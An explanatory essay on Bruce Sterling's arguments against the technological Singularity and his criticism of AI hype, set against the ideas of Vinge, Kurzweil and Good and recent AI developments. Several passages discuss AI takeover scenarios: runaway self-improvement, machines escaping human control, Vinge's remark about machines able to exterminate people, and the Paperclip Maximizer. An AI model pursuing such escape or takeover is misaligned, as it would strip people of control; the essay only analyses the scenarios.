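# Bruce Sterling's Skepticism of the Singularity and AI Hype

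## Who is Bruce Sterling, and what is the Singularity he doubts?

Bruce Sterling is an American science fiction writer and technology critic. He helped found cyberpunk, the 1980s science fiction movement concerned with computers, networks and technologically altered bodies. Since at least 2004, he has publicly argued that the technological Singularity is a badly defined idea with little substance. The Singularity is a predicted point at which technology, usually through machines smarter than people, changes the world beyond human understanding or control.

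Sterling made his name as an editor and polemicist as much as a novelist. In the 1980s he ran a combative fanzine, *Cheap Truth*, under a pseudonym, and in 1986 he edited *Mirrorshades*, the anthology that gathered the cyberpunk writers, including William Gibson and Pat Cadigan. His first nonfiction book, *The Hacker Crackdown* (1992), was about hackers and the law on the early computer networks. He later turned to design, coining "spime" in 2004 for an object that tracks its own history through radio tags and satellite positioning, and "design fiction" in his book *Shaping Things* (2005). He also blogged for *Wired* from 2003 to 2020 and spoke often at technology conferences. He came to the Singularity as a novelist rather than an AI researcher, and had already invented many posthumans, descendants of humans so altered by technology that they no longer count as human.

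### Von Neumann's remark and Vinge's forecast

The word "singularity" comes from a sentence about the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race," after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase. It appears among anecdotes about von Neumann's character and doesn't mention intelligent machines. Just before it, Ulam quotes von Neumann worrying that people might one day lose interest in science.

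Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, gave the word "Singularity" its present meaning. In an April 2005 talk for USENIX'05, he dated his own statements of the idea to a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine and a March 1993 paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium. In the paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would soon create minds greater than human ones. He saw four ways this could happen: computers that "wake up," large networks that wake up along with their users, links between people and computers so close that the users become superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

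The argument for a runaway came from the statistician I. J. Good in 1965. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpasses people at all intellectual work can design a better machine, which can design a better one still. Vinge added a comparison with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. A machine that does this much faster still would leave people roughly where people have left the animals. Vinge did not think anyone could stop this, because each advance in automation gives its owner such an advantage that a ban only ensures someone else gets it first.

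Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. He said much less about what would follow. He argued that a human-level mind running at high speed would be only "weak superhumanity," and that a dog's mind would gain no human insight from a thousand years of fast thinking. A superintelligence, which far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, would differ from people in kind. Science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate that far ran into what he called "an opaque wall across the future."

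Vinge also took seriously the possibility that the Singularity would not happen. Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with notes from 2003, stood by the 2005–2030 window but added the objection he considered strongest, that engineers might build hardware as powerful as a brain and never manage to organize it. He half-jokingly proposed a law that the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. If *E* is that effectiveness and *H* is hardware power, then *E* = *k* log *H*, and every doubling of *H* adds the same fixed amount, *k* log 2. Even if hardware grew exponentially, software would improve only linearly, and there would be no runaway. In his Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, given that September, Vinge called the Singularity "not at all a sure thing," though he still thought it the most likely future that did not involve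 a catastrophe.

### Kurzweil's curves

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor of reading machines for blind people and of music synthesizers, based his case for the Singularity on trends. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) defines it as a future period when technology changes so quickly and deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. His argument relies on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier to design, so the technology's power multiplies by a constant factor over equal periods. People tend to notice such growth late. In his parable, a lake's owner goes on vacation when lily pads cover less than 1 percent of the water. After seven doublings, the pads have spread 128-fold and killed the fish.

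He claimed that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century would therefore see about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The arithmetic works if each decade is counted at the rate it reaches by its end. The first decade then holds 20 years of progress, the next 40, and so on up to 10,240, for a total of 20,460. But it is unclear whether "progress" is a quantity that anyone can measure and find doubling.

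Kurzweil's best-known dates are 2029 for a machine that can pass as human in conversation and 2045 for the Singularity. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the 2045 date rests largely on extrapolating hardware progress and guessing how much machine computation it would take to disrupt society. By the time of his 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005. At that pace, the price falls tenfold every four to five years, so a tenfold error in the guess would move the date by no more than that. But if raw computation is the wrong thing to measure, as Vinge's worry about software suggests, the calculation gives no date at all. In a lecture reported in MIT SHASS's *Ray Kurzweil ’70 reinforces his optimism in tech progress* (2025), Kurzweil again named 2045 and said that by then people would have merged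 with AI and expanded their intelligence a millionfold.

Vinge and Kurzweil use "Singularity" for different events. Vinge called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity" and thought that without it people would get only a glut of technical riches. Kurzweil defines the Singularity by the pace of change and expects it to end in a merger that leaves no distinction between human and machine. Vinge allowed for merger too, but he expected the rules to change so completely that the world afterward would be largely unknowable, whereas Kurzweil has written long books describing that world and expects people to upgrade their minds quickly enough to adapt to it. Vinge also feared a "hard takeoff," a transition that might last less than 100 hours, and listed Kurzweil among the writers who imagine a soft one that takes years.

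A critic who shows that exponential trends flatten out seriously weakens Kurzweil's case, but Vinge used the trends mainly to set a date, and Good's argument requires only that they last long enough to produce one machine capable of designing better ones.

### Posthumans in the fiction

Sterling was writing about posthumans before Vinge's piece appeared in *Omni*. His story "Swarm," published nine months earlier in April 1982, began a cycle that led to the novel *Schismatrix* (1985). In these stories, two factions in a colonized solar system compete to show that their technology is better. The Shapers alter themselves through genetic engineering and intensive mental training, while the Mechanists use software, prosthetics and other machinery. Neither side wins, and over some two centuries humanity splits into many kinds. The Lobsters seal themselves permanently into spacesuits to live in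 the vacuum. One former prostitute and banker grows into a mass of flesh that lines the walls of a space station. By the end, some people are turning into fishlike creatures to live in the ocean of Jupiter's moon Europa. One republic keeps itself as a preserve for unmodified humans, and Earth stays human too.

The novel even includes a kind of superintelligence. A Shaper scientist breeds the Superbrights, a genetic line far cleverer than other Shapers. They prove unstable and preach the destruction of all authority, and some of their followers take up terrorism. The Shapers respond by capping the IQ of their genetic lines at 200. The Superbrights become one more troublesome faction in the novel's continuing politics, rather than ending the human era as a mind beyond the human range does in Vinge's scheme.

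"Swarm" is a darker story. It opens on a ship of the Investors, reptilelike alien traders. In the passage reprinted in *Alien Contact Anthology Story 24* (Halpern, 2011), an Investor tells the Shaper officer Simon Afriel that pursuing "mere knowledge is an immature racial trait." Afriel politely agrees but despises the Investor for it. He is traveling to an asteroid in another solar system, home to an insectlike colony with a queen, many castes and no apparent intelligence. He and a fellow Shaper, Galina Mirny, plan to copy the chemical signals that govern the colony so that the Shapers can breed its workers at home as labor and deny the Mechanists the same advantage.

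At first the creatures ignore them. Then the artificial signals upset the colony's chemistry, and the queen lays an unusual egg. It hatches into a new caste with a powerful mind and a genetic memory that draws on several species. The newcomer, which calls itself Swarm for want of a better name, explains that the colony produces intelligence only when intelligent intruders threaten it, much as a body produces antibodies. The colony has absorbed all fifteen intelligent species that came before. It breeds loyal fighters from its captives, uses them against the next visitors of the same kind, and then lets their descendants grow stupider until no mind is left. Some of the animals in the nest are descended from those species. Swarm intends the same for humanity. It adds that an intelligent race on its own lasts a few thousand years and then disappears. "They may have become gods, or ghosts," it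 says of such races, and it has no wish to join them.

Swarm claims that intelligence helps a species win particular fights but not survive in the long run. The lineage that survives can grow a mind when it needs one and do without it the rest of the time. That is a bleak answer to anyone who thinks greater intelligence is the obvious next step for a species, but it comes from a captor whose colony knows intelligent species mainly as invaders it has beaten. Swarm also admits that it cannot tell whether the vanished races died or went somewhere beyond its perception. The story therefore leaves open whether intelligence kills a species. It suggests that a species which follows its intelligence far enough will become something else, and that those it leaves behind may be unable to tell whether it succeeded or went extinct. The Singularity would look much like this to someone who missed it. Vinge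 later called the Singularity "the dual of Fermi's Paradox," the puzzle of why humans see no sign of other civilizations.

*Holy Fire* (1996) raises the same question through one person. An old woman undergoes a radical and highly intrusive treatment that gives her a second youth, but it also makes her a different kind of being from the woman who wanted it. Vinge had raised this problem in 1993, when he wrote that a mind that lived indefinitely would have to keep growing and wondered what fellow-feeling it could still have for the soul it started as.

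Sterling's story "Maneki Neko" (1998) features a fairly mild networked intelligence. Tsuyoshi Shimizu, who lives in Tokyo, takes part in a gift economy that an AI network organizes and tracks, according to Lightspeed's *TANSTAAFL! (There Ain’t No Such Thing as a Free Lunch)*. His handheld device suggests small favors. Writing Atlas' *Maneki Neko* describes the device telling him to order another coffee in his usual coffee shop. The favors also make him a pawn in a software pirate's revenge. Sterling told Lightspeed (2011) that he wrote the story for a Japanese magazine, as the kind of thing he might have written if he had been a Japanese writer.

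Vinge liked the story enough to cite it twice in 2005, but he classified it differently each time. In April he placed it under programming as "an exercise in sociology." By September he had moved it to a list of works in which the internet "attains unquestioned life and intelligence." The April label fits better, because the network steers people through many small, easy requests and nobody in the story has to decide whether it is alive.

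### The limits of the computer revolution

None of these stories commits Sterling to a forecast. He could imagine Superbrights without expecting them to exist, and Swarm's opinion of intelligence is not necessarily his own. His opinions are easier to find in *Science or Fiction*, a talk he gave to designers in San Francisco in October 1994. The text reached the web through a mailing list, and the host who posted it had not verified it. In the talk, Sterling (1994) asked where the computer revolution might stop. He reasoned that the century had been full of revolutions and all of them had died, so this one presumably would too.

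Sterling did not expect physics to stop computers from becoming more powerful. He cited an estimate that computers in the United States were using about as much electricity as Brazil, but he expected chips to become more efficient. Their processing power was doubling roughly every eighteen months, and lately a little faster. The speed of light was a hard limit, but engineers could get around it by linking a million chips together or letting a problem run longer. Sterling was about as optimistic about hardware as Vinge had been a year before.

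Sterling next considered human ability. He said people had "luckily been spared" genuine artificial intelligence "at least so far," so all the initiative in computing still came from human brains, many of them ill suited to the work. He dismissed this as a phantom problem, because even if only 1 percent of the world's 5.7 billion people had the talent, that made 57 million. His brief remark about AI was not an argument that it cannot exist, and "luckily" suggests that he would not have welcomed it.

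The limits he took seriously lay in commerce, art and politics. Software companies made money by selling the same program repeatedly as upgrades, and he thought software patents drained energy from the field. Viruses had spoiled what might have been a worldwide culture of free software. Digital artists were worst off, because their work was lost along with the machines it ran on. He feared even the best of them might end up like the Russian Constructivists, artists of the 1910s and 1920s who were so taken with technology that they failed to see what their work was serving.

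Sterling was most serious about politics. He predicted that governments would someday discover that some part of the computer revolution had escaped their control, perhaps encryption or black-market banking, but more likely something nobody had heard of yet. The experts would shrug, the voters would panic, and politicians would turn to the police. He thought even a victory for the free internet would settle little, because visionaries like Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose estimates of the brain's computing power Vinge had used, would follow it with even more "absolutely crazy stuff." Sterling gave the example of brain implants, asking who would get them, whether they would be compulsory at birth, and whether the police could search them. He did not believe that markets could answer such questions.

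Sterling called the computer revolution "ninety percent hype" but added that it was not all hype. He said people overestimate what will happen in five years and underestimate what will happen in fifty. He did not use the word Singularity or mention Vinge in the talk. Ten years later, he challenged the idea directly in a lecture for the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking.

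## What are his arguments against the Singularity, and do they hold?

Sterling gave *The Singularity* (2004) as a lecture in San Francisco on June 11, 2004. People who quote it are mostly quoting a summary that Stewart Brand, a founder of Long Now, posted three days later as *Bruce Sterling* (2004). The talk ran for 76 minutes, according to the audio listing *Bruce Sterling on The Singularity*, and Brand's summary takes about five minutes to read. In Edge's *SALT*, Brand said the hardest part of running the series was squeezing an hour's talk into a couple of hundred words. His summary dates Vinge's idea to 1984 instead of 1983, and its quotation of von Neumann's remark doesn't match Ulam's sentence. It is probably a fair guide to Sterling's arguments, but a less reliable one to his exact words.

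### The undefined word

Sterling called the Singularity an end-of-history notion that, like most such notions, was showing its age. He argued that the world still made sense even though the period Vinge had named for the Singularity was about to begin. He also pointed out that computer networks had become much faster but water networks had not, and water was running short. The idea reminded him of the dot-com bubble because it had no business model. He expanded on that criticism nine years later.

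His best argument concerned the word "intelligence." If people don't define it, he said, "it is very easy to divide by zero" and arrive at infinite speed. The joke is mathematically apt. Suppose a number *I* measures the intelligence of a machine that improves itself. If the rate of improvement is proportional to *I*, intelligence grows exponentially but never becomes infinite. If the rate is proportional to *I*², then *I* = *I*₀ / (1 − *kI*₀*t*), where *I*₀ is the starting level, *k* is a constant and *t* is time. The denominator reaches zero when *t* = 1/(*kI*₀), so intelligence becomes infinite on a particular date.

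But the explosion depends on the choice of scale. The scale *J* = 1 − *I*₀/*I* ranks the same machines in the same order, yet *J* equals *kI*₀*t*, so it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1. Anyone who predicts infinite speed has to explain why *I*, rather than *J*, is the right scale.

This argument does not depend on a forecast, and nothing machines have done since 2004 has weakened it. It is most damaging to people who draw intelligence as a curve on a graph. Good's argument needed only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Vinge avoided a single scale too. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge, 2007), the notes for his own Long Now lecture, defines the Singularity as the arrival of creatures that surpass humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension." Such a machine would be smarter than people on any sensible scale, but the definition leaves open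 how quickly it could build a better one.

Sterling later took a harder line. Boing Boing (2006) published a conference talk in which he said that computers are boxes of circuitry that don't think, don't know things and have no literal memories. In his 2015 essay for Edge's *Thinking Machines*, he added that real intelligence has a gender, because human brains do. If software can reproduce a brain's intelligence, he argued, it should also be able to reproduce the brain's femininity, and he saw no sign of AI enthusiasts trying. That is a fair objection to anyone who hopes to copy a person into a computer and leave the body behind. It matters much less for a machine that only has to perform tasks, since a program can find a valid proof, for example, without thinking like a man or a woman.

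### Bombs, LSD and computer viruses

Sterling looked for earlier events that resembled a Singularity and found the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. The bomb was sudden and seemed to open a hopeful new era, but it became another tool and another problem. LSD felt world-changing to the people who took it, and by 2004 it had mostly gone. Viruses multiplied exponentially across the internet. These are good examples of how easily people mistake a shock for the end of history. But unlike Good's machine, a bomb can't design a better version of itself.

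A 2010 blog post, *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, describes a stronger precedent for Sterling's argument than LSD. It says that the Singularity has already happened, as the industrial revolution, and was over by the end of 1918. Technology grew exponentially, even geniuses failed to extrapolate it, and human society and psychology changed profoundly. Machines helped people build better machines, yet people could still live in and argue about the world that followed. Drugs returned to the debate in 2013, when The Dish's *Have No Fear Of Killer Robots* quoted the writer Walter Russell Mead on a "soft singularity." Mead took the idea from the political scientist Francis Fukuyama, who thought that drugs such as Prozac and Adderall might let people choose their state of mind by adjusting the dose.

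Sterling also compared the Singularity's supporters to virus writers. They were passionate, loosely organized and basically gentle, and the police could easily have rounded them up. He thought a smooth line on a graph had mesmerized them, so they saw no need to raise money, motivate voters or persuade the press. He sorted the public's reactions into five kinds:

- Most people had not heard of the Singularity and didn't care.
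- Transhumanists wanted to become superhuman.
- Passive believers waited for what he called "the Rapture of the Nerds."
- A shrinking group was terrified, though he thought its members too fashionable to fear the same apocalypse for long.
- A resistance wanted to give up some technologies before they became dangerous.

The list classifies people by temperament and doesn't address their arguments. Vinge doesn't fit it well, since he thought the Singularity likely, disliked much of what it might bring and didn't believe anyone could stop it. The list's most important omission turned out to be companies that build the technology to make money.

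Sterling mocked the Singularity, but he shared some of the fears of people who took it seriously. He associated the resistance on the list with Bill Joy, the computer scientist who had argued in *Wired* in 2000 for relinquishment, the deliberate decision not to develop a technology judged too dangerous. Brand described Sterling as a fellow traveler of this group and quoted him as saying, "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about."

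Brand's summary doesn't explain "industrialized." The word ordinarily describes what happened to weavers, whose craft became a series of routine steps on machines that somebody else owned. Sterling's 2015 essay suggests that he had ownership in mind. He called Siri, Apple's voice assistant, an "actress machine" whose performance helps Apple sell music, rent movies and promote its apps. Talk of Siri's intelligence or feelings, he argued, distracts people from how such services redistribute power, money and influence. This worry doesn't depend on a Singularity, and mathematics now offers an example. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, December 2026) described how a team of AI agents, guided by a single mathematician, Carlo Pagano, proved one case of a famous prediction in number theory. The agents ran on an internal Google model.

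### Life afterward, and three ways to prevent it

In the lecture, Sterling then supposed that a Singularity did happen. Vinge held that nobody could describe the world beyond it, but Sterling thought a few things were safe to say. People living after it would not feel that they were "post" anything, and most of their lives would seem banal to them. There would be several Singularities on different schedules, and more would keep coming. It would all be messy, and people would still die.

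He had already made this case in his book *Tomorrow Now* (2002). In a review, Shaviro quotes its claim that posthumans would be "just as bored and frustrated as humans ever were." The book also explains why one transformation would not be the last. Parents who gave a child a fixed genetic upgrade at birth would soon find it out of date, like an old version of Windows. Vinge also allowed for a messy transition. His notes in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* describe a soft takeoff in which people might disagree about exactly when it began and ended. But Sterling's argument about boredom is reassuring only if humans or their descendants survive, and Vinge had listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. Extinction would be no less bad if a machine civilization later found its own affairs routine.

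Sterling also seems to come closest to answering Kurzweil at length in *Tomorrow Now*. Shaviro credits the book with refuting both Kurzweil and Moravec. The argument is that computers perform particular functions, so they become extensions of people and have no reason to replace them. If they ever did replace people, they would do so by becoming part of them, perhaps too gradually for anyone to notice. Kurzweil would accept most of this, since he expects humans and machines to merge. He and Sterling disagree about whether the merger would be a momentous event. Both the book and the lecture came out before *The Singularity Is Near*, so neither deals with its calculations, and Sterling's later remarks about Kurzweil are brief.

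Sterling ended the lecture with ways to slow a Singularity down. Scientists could reverse their system of prestige by honoring restraint above dangerous discoveries and awarding a Nobel Prize for relinquishment. Commerce could destroy scientific prestige by turning researchers into mercenaries and harried office workers, although he said this would still be dangerous. Or a new technology could level a few cities, after which a frightened world government would watch everyone and imprison the technologists: "Into the steel cage, Mr. Singularity." He allowed that benevolent charities might do the job more gently.

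Vinge argued in 1993 that banning a technology only hands it to someone else. Only the world government fully answers that objection, because it would leave no rival outside the ban, but Sterling plainly didn't want to live under it. A prize would restrain only scientists who care about prizes. As for commerce, companies have since taken over much of AI research, and their money has sped it up.

A listener posting as lodurr in the MetaFilter discussion *One for the Copper Tops* (2004) said Sterling's key argument in the recording was the broader one that a Singularity requires many people and institutions to let it happen. This is a better argument than the charge that nobody wanted it. People who call the event inevitable can forget that companies, voters and governments would have to make choices along the way, however capable the machines become.

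Sterling still admired the idea as fiction. In a blogger's partial transcript, *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling*, he explains that a Singularity in a story's past lets a novelist leave strange wreckage around and bend the plot at will, as the gods do at Troy. He thought Vinge had made a fruitful mistake, which he valued more in science fiction than dull accuracy. His serious complaint was that people were losing their sense of a future. He thought they needed to picture what came next and know that more would follow, but a Singularity gave them an end date.

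### Vinge's failed dreams

Vinge agreed that a Singularity would make long-term thinking impractical. In his own Long Now talk in February 2007, he therefore described futures without one, though he still expected it to happen. In his notes, the Singularity's failure to arrive begins with software, an old worry of his. Programmers' largest projects collapse so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Customers then stop buying faster chips and manufacturers slow down, so Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, fails before reaching any physical limit. He called this period the Age of Failed Dreams and imagined old nerds in 2040 asking plaintively where the Singularity was.

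He didn't expect a world without a Singularity to be calm. In one scenario, environmental stress pushes countries back into a nuclear standoff that ends in "one bad afternoon" and eventually in extinction. In a happier one, education spreads and the population settles at around three billion. In a third, which he found more plausible than this golden age, civilization repeatedly collapses and recovers, and archaeologists dig through old software for lost tools. He mainly advised establishing self-sufficient settlements in space, because humanity was running only one experiment.

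Vinge was oddly relaxed about machines surpassing people. According to the foundation's summary of his *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?* (2007), he thought such machines would be wise enough to keep humans as a backup. When someone asked how long the machines might be clever enough to exterminate people but not yet wise enough to spare them, he answered, "About four hours."

Vinge's talk is more useful than most replies to Sterling because Vinge said what would count against his own prediction. As of late 2026, the evidence mostly favors Vinge. Demand for advanced chips has not collapsed, and software is no longer the work of human engineers alone. His predicted window for the Singularity also runs until 2030, and he stood by it in his notes for a later talk (Vinge 2010).

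### "All the symptoms are absent"

Sterling returned to the subject when the website Edge asked its contributors what people should worry about. He answered in four paragraphs that they shouldn't worry about the Singularity (Edge, 2013). Much of his answer replies to Vinge's 1993 paper, sometimes in Vinge's own phrases. Sterling wrote that twenty years had passed and "all the symptoms are absent."

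Sterling first argued that a Singularity had no business model. Google had just hired Kurzweil, but Sterling argued that a commercial firm would not pay for a cataclysm that ended the human era. He added that no major power group was trying to provoke a Singularity, and that "nobody who matters" saw a reason to.

Critics replied quickly, and Dvorsky (2013) collected several of their responses in *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark*, adding his own. Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* found the claim baffling, because if AI failed, it would be for technical reasons, not for lack of people hoping to get rich. The psychologist Gary Marcus wrote in *The New Yorker* that Sterling's optimism had little to do with reality. Dvorsky cited an AI researcher's estimate that replacing keyword search with real question answering was worth about a trillion dollars, and he expected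 the Pentagon to pursue military AI to keep other countries from getting ahead.

The critics were right that AI would attract money. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (The Next Web, October 2026). The total includes leases of up to thirty years and some items unrelated to AI. The build-out has pushed Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, into negative free cash flow. This spending does not prove that AI will earn back its costs, so a narrow doubt about the business model remains. But Sterling said that nobody powerful would want to try, and leading laboratories now openly pursue superintelligence. Meta put the word in the name of its AI division in 2025.

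Sterling was wrong to assume that a company would have to decide whether to finance the end of the human era. It can pay for a better search engine, then a better programmer, then a better researcher, and expect a profit from each. Drum made this point when he wrote that a Singularity, if it came, would grow naturally out of AI without anyone drawing up a business model for it.

Sterling's claim about hardware has held up better. He wrote that it was not accelerating "beyond all hope of control," and it still isn't. Computing has become far cheaper since 2013, but people choose to build each factory and data center. Vinge, though, used "exponential runaway" to describe progress in general once minds greater than human ones were driving it. He thought creating those minds would require more powerful hardware, so he would have expected orderly growth in chips beforehand.

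Sterling was also right that phones connected to distant data centers were a different kind of computing from the artificial brains people had imagined in the 1990s, but he drew the wrong conclusion. The same data centers proved good for training and running large AI models, and the phones gave those models an enormous audience. In 2015 he predicted that the problem of machines that think would never reach the public stage. In 2026 he conceded that he had not foreseen machines that talk.

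The essay also said that machines were no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s. This may still be true. There is no agreed test for self-awareness, and a chatbot's fluent description of its inner life doesn't settle whether it has one. Dvorsky replied that self-awareness was the wrong thing to look for, because the danger came from efficient systems that would operate beyond human understanding and control. He was partly wrong to expect those systems to be highly specialized, like the stock-trading programs of the time, since today's leading models are general. But he was right to separate awareness from ability. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) described how an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem about the possible shapes of space. A computer has checked the main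 result, and the proof is correct whether or not the model was aware of anything.

That result also makes it hard to claim that none of the symptoms have appeared. In 1993, Vinge listed the signs he expected on the way to a Singularity, the most concrete being automation taking over "higher and higher level jobs." He noted that mathematics programs already relieved people of drudgery. Machines now do some of the most difficult work in mathematics. He also expected true technological unemployment, which has not arrived. The American unemployment rate was 4.0 percent in November 2026 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026).

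The symptom that matters most to Good's argument is AI that speeds up the development of AI. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has given two accounts of it. Decrypt (October 2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* that the laboratory had found no significant acceleration, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the laboratory's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Its Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. The News International (November 2026) reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, had called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors,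 a major factor in recent gains.

Both accounts could be true. AI might do much of the work on each new model while models improve no faster than before, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Runaway improvement would require AI's help to outpace that growing difficulty, and DeepMind's October figures don't show this happening. But those figures have the weakness Sterling identified in 2004, since an index that rises steadily on one scale may be accelerating on another. Timing a fixed piece of research with and without AI would be more informative, because people agree on how to measure time.

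Sterling wrote that the Singularity was no more worth fearing than "a landing of Martian tripods." Another essay on Edge argued that even a 1 percent chance of a Singularity within a lifetime would justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP on studying it and deciding what to do. The match between the two percentages is arbitrary, but the point about small probabilities is sound, and pointing to the absence of symptoms is not enough to answer it. In a conversation that Gizmodo excerpted the following year, Sterling still denied that a Singularity was approaching and called it an excellent idea for science fiction.

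Sterling was vague about what people should worry about instead of the Singularity. He borrowed Vinge's phrase for a world without superhuman minds, "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed," and said there was "all kinds of mayhem in that junkyard," but he didn't say what kinds. His 2004 remark about industrialized cognition would have been a more useful warning and would have held up better than the reassurance he gave.

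## How does he explain technology hype, and what does he say of the AI boom?

In 1994, Sterling called the computer revolution "ninety percent hype." Hype is publicity that promises more from a technology than the evidence supports, often to attract money or attention. Sterling was well placed to watch it for much of the next quarter century, as he wrote the *Wired* blog *Beyond the Beyond* and gave the closing talk year after year at the technology conference of South by Southwest (SXSW), a festival in Austin, Texas.

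### The blog and the closing talk

When Sterling left a smaller blog for *Wired*, he told his readers to expect a San Francisco crowd and more "dancing-baloney." There he reposted announcements and manifestos at length and interrupted them with short comments, so readers saw the industry's own language alongside his opinion of it. He knew how such language works because he had coined some of it. In his 2006 talk on spimes, he called the word an "attention pointer." He didn't necessarily expect it to stick, but he needed a short noun to make people look at a kind of object that barely existed. A startup founder needs such a noun too, and an investor who has learned it can easily forget that the product doesn't exist yet.

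He also thought forecasting had lost its mystique. In *end of an era* (2006), a reader saying goodbye to his articles in the print magazine quoted a passage claiming that "futurism itself has no future." The tools of futurism had once belonged to an elite, but now anyone with a blog could be a pundit.

By January 2020 the complaint was that there was too little to hype. Boing Boing's *Welcome to 2020 and your annual State of the World discussion* (2020) reprinted a post from the conversation that Sterling and the writer Jon Lebkowsky hold every January on the WELL, an early online community. According to the post, the big companies had consolidated, no garage startup threatened them, and it was getting "hard to find any genuine technical novelty." The complaint was poorly timed, because in May, the month Sterling's blog *Beyond the Beyond* ended, OpenAI described GPT-3, a large language model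 (a system trained on text to predict what comes next). ChatGPT grew out of that work.

According to MIT Technology Review's *SXSW Day 5* (2007), the festival ended with Bruce Sterling every year. That year he criticized mash-up artists and, as he later recalled, predicted that blogs would be extinct by 2017. His own blog continued until 2020.

In his talk *SXSW 2013*, Sterling (2013) described a visit to Walnut Canyon in Arizona, where cliff dwellers flourished from about 1100 to 1250. They stored snow in ceramic pots, owned parrots from Mexico, and were the cleverest people any of their neighbors had heard of. Then they left, and their stone houses still stand empty. He expected the personal computer to go the same way. He listed the casualties of what the industry called "disruption," including bookstores, newspapers and the science fiction magazines he had loved. Digital technology, he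 said, reduced everyone to the condition of musicians. He wanted the audience to admit that they had killed something and lived off it, though he didn't ask them to stop.

He also attacked the word "better." Speakers at the festival liked to say that they were making the world better, but he said that nobody had a "better-o-meter" and that betterness was a value judgment rather than a quantity like mass or velocity. He had long made the same objection to the Singularity, that people draw a rising line without saying what it measures. He didn't apply this objection to his own claim, in the same talk, that things had gotten worse "across the board" since 2008, though that claim also needs a measure.

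Sterling could get excited about new gadgets too. He called himself quite a fan of Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera and a small display, and thought that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin was filling the gap left by Steve Jobs. Google stopped selling Glass to the public less than two years later.

According to The Hedgehog Review's *Where's the Betterness*, much of the 2013 festival dismayed the writer Jacob Silverman, but he found some solace in Sterling's talk. SXSW's *Bruce Sterling Closing Remarks* (2014) used Sterling's criticism of the festival to advertise his next "annual closing rant", recalling his argument that disruption was merely a nicer word for death and destruction.

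*Bruce Sterling on several histories that haven’t happened yet* recounts a later closing talk in which Sterling discussed automation. He reasoned from driverless cars and a shrinking welfare state to a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He then sketched several societies that might result, including one whose cities had become giant universities modeled on Plato's Academy. Considering several possible futures is useful for a critic of hype because sales pitches usually present only one.

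### Mardi Gras

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The following summer, Sterling (2023) wrote in his *Newsweek* essay *IT'S HERE!* that he had seen many computer crazes but that this one was "sheer Mardi Gras." He advised readers to enjoy the carnival, knowing that Lent and its remorse would follow.

In an explanation excerpted by Boing Boing, Sterling says that social media spreads such crazes easily and that even a far-fetched one can pay if its promoters "cash out early enough." His example was the NFT, a tradable digital certificate of ownership, which he compared to the South Sea Bubble, the English share craze of 1720. Someone who buys at $10 and sells at $50 makes $40, whether the price then doubles or falls to nothing. The product doesn't have to work, as long as people believe in it until the promoter sells. This explains why hype survives so many disappointments, but it doesn't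 help identify hype in advance, because the early backers of a good product also make money.

Sterling saw one important difference in AI, which was that the people building it were on social media too, sharing code and business plans. Companies had also published techniques they might have kept secret. Mobs of volunteers were building AI at great speed, and the crowd was so large that no one felt responsible for the outcome. He overstated the role of the volunteers, since GPT-4, the most capable model of 2023, came from a company that kept its workings secret. By 2024 he was calling AI "big tech oligarchy," a phrase that Wheaton College's *The artistic merits of automated statistics* used to announce a talk.

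Sterling did not think money was the only motive. In another essay, which (Roughly) Daily quoted, he complained that AI's builders hid the real allure of their work, which was that "everybody does it to feel transcendent." He can't know that about everybody, but the remark adds a motive missing from the account of early sellers. People who believe they are changing the universe will sincerely repeat an exaggerated promise, even when they have nothing to sell.

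### Three monsters

Much of Sterling's *Newsweek* essay is about what he called AI's folk stories. He wrote that such stories are never facts, but that people shaken by something new need monsters to help them learn how to feel about it. His three examples are Roko's Basilisk, the Masked Shoggoth and the Paperclip Maximizer, an AI that pursues the harmless goal of making paperclips until it has used up everything else.

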